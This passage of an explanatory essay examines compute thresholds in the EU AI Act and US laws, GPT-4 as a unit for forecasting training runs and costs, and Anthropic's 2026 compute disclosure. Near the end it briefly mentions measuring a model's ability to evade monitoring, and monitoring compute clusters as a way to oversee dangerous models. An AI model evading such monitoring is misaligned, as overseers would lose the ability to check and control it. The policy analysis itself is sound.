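Other critics doubt that compute is the right measure, wherever the threshold is set. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones in 2023, so a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning over time. It also questions whether the Act's "high-impact capabilities" are the same as dangerous capabilities or systemic risks. Raising the threshold would address neither objection and could worsen the first, because more small but capable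 models would escape the presumption. The Commission would then have to designate them one at a time.

The case for keeping a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate its training compute before it has a model to test, so it can find out in advance which duties will apply. Benchmark scores are available only after the developer has paid for training. The European Commission uses a separate criterion of 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose, partly because training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

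This is a good argument for having some compute threshold, but it doesn't favour 10^25 over 10^26, as developers could plan around either. They can't easily plan around a threshold that might change halfway through a training project. Regulators have to weigh this drawback of frequent updates against the drawback of a fixed threshold, which would cover more and more ordinary models.

The threshold has not changed so far. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.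 The official text as of 27 July 2026 includes that year's amendments to the Act, and Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

### The 10^26 line in the United States

The main American thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share information about their testing. As Clark notes, the order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26 to define a frontier model.

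Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about a fifth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and even an error of a factor of three would leave GPT-4 below it. Among models with a numerical estimate on Epoch's mid-2025 list, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above the threshold, and Epoch grades the Claude figure "Speculative". A threshold that high can also exclude newer and more capable models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026 if McCandlish's statement about their compute is right.

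## GPT-4 as a unit for counting and forecasting training runs

Few people have any feel for 10^29 FLOP, so Epoch and others often express a large training run as a multiple of GPT-4, a model whose abilities many readers know. The uncertainty in GPT-4's compute matters a lot when the figure goes into the calculation, but hardly at all when it only helps readers picture the answer.

### Training runs in 2030

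In a 2024 report on whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, if GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP, and Epoch compares the increase to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes 6.6 years to increase 10,000 times, so a trend starting at GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in late 2029.

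Epoch studied four possible obstacles and estimated the largest run that each would allow. The last column divides its figures by 2×10^25.

| Obstacle | Largest feasible run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3×10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across many US sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5×10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
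| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Unavoidable delays between steps of the computation | 3×10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch expected power to run short first. It based its estimate for a 2×10^29 FLOP run in 2030 on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with a total power demand of about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving a demand about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

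That calculation doesn't use GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 turned out to have taken half as much compute as Epoch thinks, the 2030 run would still be 2×10^29 FLOP and need 6 gigawatts, but it would be 20,000 times GPT-4 instead of 10,000.

### Counting runs and models

The estimate matters more when GPT-4's training run is used as a unit of computing capacity. In December 2025, Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 70 in the time OpenAI reportedly took to do one. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

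Lee combined Epoch's figures for GPT-4's compute and training time with Epoch's estimates of each site's computing power. Lee used 16-bit speeds because GPT-4 was reportedly trained at that precision. At 2.1×10^25 FLOP per run, 23 runs a month take 4.8×10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4 took half as much compute, the same building could do 46 runs a month. A lab could also fit in more runs by training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

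These figures measure capacity. They don't mean that Microsoft will train GPT-4 another 23 times every month. A lab could use the same chips for one much larger run or for thousands of small experiments.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That threshold is 4.8 times the GPT-4 estimate. Epoch first projects the size of the largest run each year from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run much as it was from 2010 to 2024, with a few models close behind and many far smaller. Finally, it projects how many notable models will be released, draws that many from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

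In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would require a $200 billion cluster by 2030, and 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by then. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls at $30 billion and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest, so about 10 models pass the threshold by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, which has a trillion-dollar cluster, about 80 models pass it by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

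Epoch counts training runs rather than products, and excludes unannounced models. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The GPT-4 estimate is a minor input. Epoch records each past model's compute as a fraction of the largest training run of its time, so an error in GPT-4's compute would distort only the fractions for models released while GPT-4 was the largest, which are a small part of the 15 years of data.

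### A hundredfold for each generation

OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much compute for each whole-numbered GPT as for the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The rule is approximate. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Starting from GPT-4, the rule would put GPT-5 at about 2×10^27 FLOP and GPT-6 at about 2×10^29, the amount Epoch considered feasible by 2030. Half a generation would be a tenfold increase, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2×10^26 FLOP.

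GPT-5 broke this pattern, as Epoch thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, and not with 100 times as much as GPT-4. This happened because labs changed how they train models. Until 2024, most labs used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a lab could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match what previously took $200 million and $2 million.

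OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch believes OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic was ahead on coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5. Epoch also suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. In September 2025, Epoch's best guess was that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because labs could not keep increasing post-training compute so quickly without increasing total training compute.

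A model's version number and rank are no longer good guides to its training compute. Epoch estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, which comes to a factor of 56 over the same period. Both can be true because the largest models often weren't the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

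### From chip-hours to dollars

GPT-4 is also a reference point for the cost of training. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2024*, estimated that the compute to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and the compute to train Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. The Index produced these estimates with Epoch by multiplying chip-hours by the price of renting the chips from a cloud provider. Dividing $78 million by the 57 million A100-hours in Epoch's database gives about $1.37 an hour.

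Epoch's collaboration with the Index has continued since that edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a section on trends in parameters and compute, and its chart of notable models by country, which Stark Insider (2026) reproduces, lists Epoch as the source.

Cottier and colleagues, who include members of both organisations, later argued that rental prices overstate what large labs pay, since labs tend to own their chips or negotiate private deals. Their preferred method charges a training run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it:

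cost = value of a chip when training starts × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 represents the rate at which chips lose value as better ones come out. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. With 25,000 chips, that is $32,000 each, including a share of the servers and networking. By the start of training, about two years after the A100 came out, each would have been worth about $16,800:

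$16,800 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 = $35 million

Electricity is about 9% of the total on average, which would raise this to $38 million. The published estimate is $40 million.

These methods measure different costs, so people can correctly cite $40 million, $78 million or $800 million for the same run. A company that wanted to repeat the run on its own hardware would first have needed the $800 million. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at $90 million, excluding staff.

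All three figures for the run depend on the number of chips, and the first two also depend on how long the chips ran. None depends on utilisation. If OpenAI's chips did less useful work per hour than Epoch assumes, GPT-4's compute would be lower but its cost would be the same. If SemiAnalysis's later count of 20,000 chips is right, the cost falls by a fifth.

Cottier and colleagues also use GPT-4 as the starting point for a forecast. The cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Extending that growth from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 gives about $1 billion for the most expensive announced model at the start of 2027.

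### Predicting GPT-4's own compute

Before anyone could use GPT-4 as a unit, forecasters tried to estimate its training compute. One calculation from early 2023 assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s, each doing 160 trillion useful FLOP/s, for one to six months. The median result was 5.6×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of Epoch's later estimate. It was too low because the calculation assumed too few chips, with even the top of the range well short of the reported 25,000. The range for training time was fine, and the assumed speed, about 51% utilisation, was if anything too high. Metaculus forecasters came closer with 1.3×10^25 FLOP, about 60% of Epoch's estimate.

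Metaculus resolved that question but declared its other question about the same quantity ambiguous, so a forecaster who used the same estimate for both could have been scored only on the first.

The question about a Chinese lab reaching 10% of GPT-4's compute avoids this problem because it also gives the threshold in FLOP. Revising the estimate of GPT-4's compute would not change that threshold, though someone still has to estimate the Chinese model's compute.

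### What an error would change

Suppose Epoch's estimate is twice the true figure. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, the effect on a forecast date is:

shift in years = ln(2) ÷ ln(5) = 0.43, or about five months

If GPT-4's true compute were half of Epoch's estimate, a run of 10,000 times that compute would arrive five months earlier than a forecaster using Epoch's figure expects. An estimate three times too high would bring the date forward by eight months. Because training compute grows so fast, even an error of a factor of 31, the literal meaning of Epoch's "Speculative" grade, would move the date by only about two years.

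That assumes the forecaster knows from other evidence how large today's biggest runs are. A forecaster who starts the trend at GPT-4 and asks when training runs will use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute gets the same date whatever GPT-4's compute was. But the trend would reach a fixed amount, such as 2×10^29 FLOP, five months later if GPT-4's compute were half as large.

An error in the starting estimate shifts the forecast more when growth is slower. Training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate, halving the starting estimate delays the projected billion-dollar run by over nine months.

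Any error in the GPT-4 estimate also carries over in full when someone uses it to calculate another model's compute. For example, OpenAI's published scaling chart gives the compute of every smaller run as a fraction of GPT-4's. A run at one ten-thousandth would be 2.1×10^21 FLOP on Epoch's estimate and half that if the estimate is twice too high, and later growth in training compute doesn't correct the error. The error matters more when a legal threshold is involved. A developer that knew only that its model had taken 60% of GPT-4's compute would get 1.3×10^25 FLOP from Epoch's figure and conclude that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold applied. With half of Epoch's figure, it would get 6×10^24 FLOP and conclude that the threshold did not apply.

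### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the year's Claude models had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that the total includes post-training, so the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

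The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish counted some models that had advanced the frontier among the majority, but did not name them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement could still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities with a score of 174. Nobody outside Anthropic can say that it took less than five GPT-4s.

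Outsiders' estimates were still too high. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3×10^26 FLOP, and now thinks it may have been a quarter of that. Anthropic also seems to have expected larger runs by now. According to a note on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

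Anthropic has plenty of computing power. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. On Lee's figures, the Atlanta data center could do a 10^26 FLOP run in about six days if the work spread efficiently across the whole site. Forecasts of capacity like Lee's therefore look fine, but the disclosure casts doubt on the assumption that labs with more capacity will make each final run correspondingly larger.

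Epoch projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. The news makes the lower half of that range more likely, but it isn't enough to reject the median. Anthropic is only one developer, its largest models may well be above the threshold, and Epoch would in any case count several Claude releases as one if they came from the same pretraining run. But a count based on outside estimates could include models that never passed the threshold, a mistake McCandlish thinks people routinely make.

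The disclosure casts more doubt on compute as a measure of progress. McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. There was already reason for doubt in the results of OpenAI's models. On Anthropic's internal capability score, o3 got 149 and GPT-4.5 got 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), which reports on Jared Kaplan's post. Yet ranking the two by compute would reverse that order, since Epoch estimates that o3 used less than three times GPT-4's compute and expects that GPT-4.5 used nearly as much training compute as Grok 4, the largest run it knows of.

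Pretraining loss also ranks them wrongly, since GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for limits on AI development. According to 凤凰网, he would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures can't be expressed as multiples of GPT-4's training compute.

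Some proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that dangerous models may soon need too little compute for this monitoring to work. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that matching Anthropic's first Fable model would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the best current methods.

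### Anthropic's case for a 10^25 threshold

McCandlish wants regulators to keep using compute but lower the threshold, and to also consider capabilities and the speed of AI-assisted research. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and that because of it the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, more of its models fall between the two thresholds, and the change would affect it more than most developers.

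David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

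After McCandlish's statement four days later, that comparison looked out of date, at least for Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of Sacks's figure, and some of them were at the frontier. Sacks's concern about start-ups is better founded. The proposed threshold is the same as the EU's, so Clark's point about how many companies can afford such a run applies to it too. The number of those companies the law would cover depends on how it defines a large developer.
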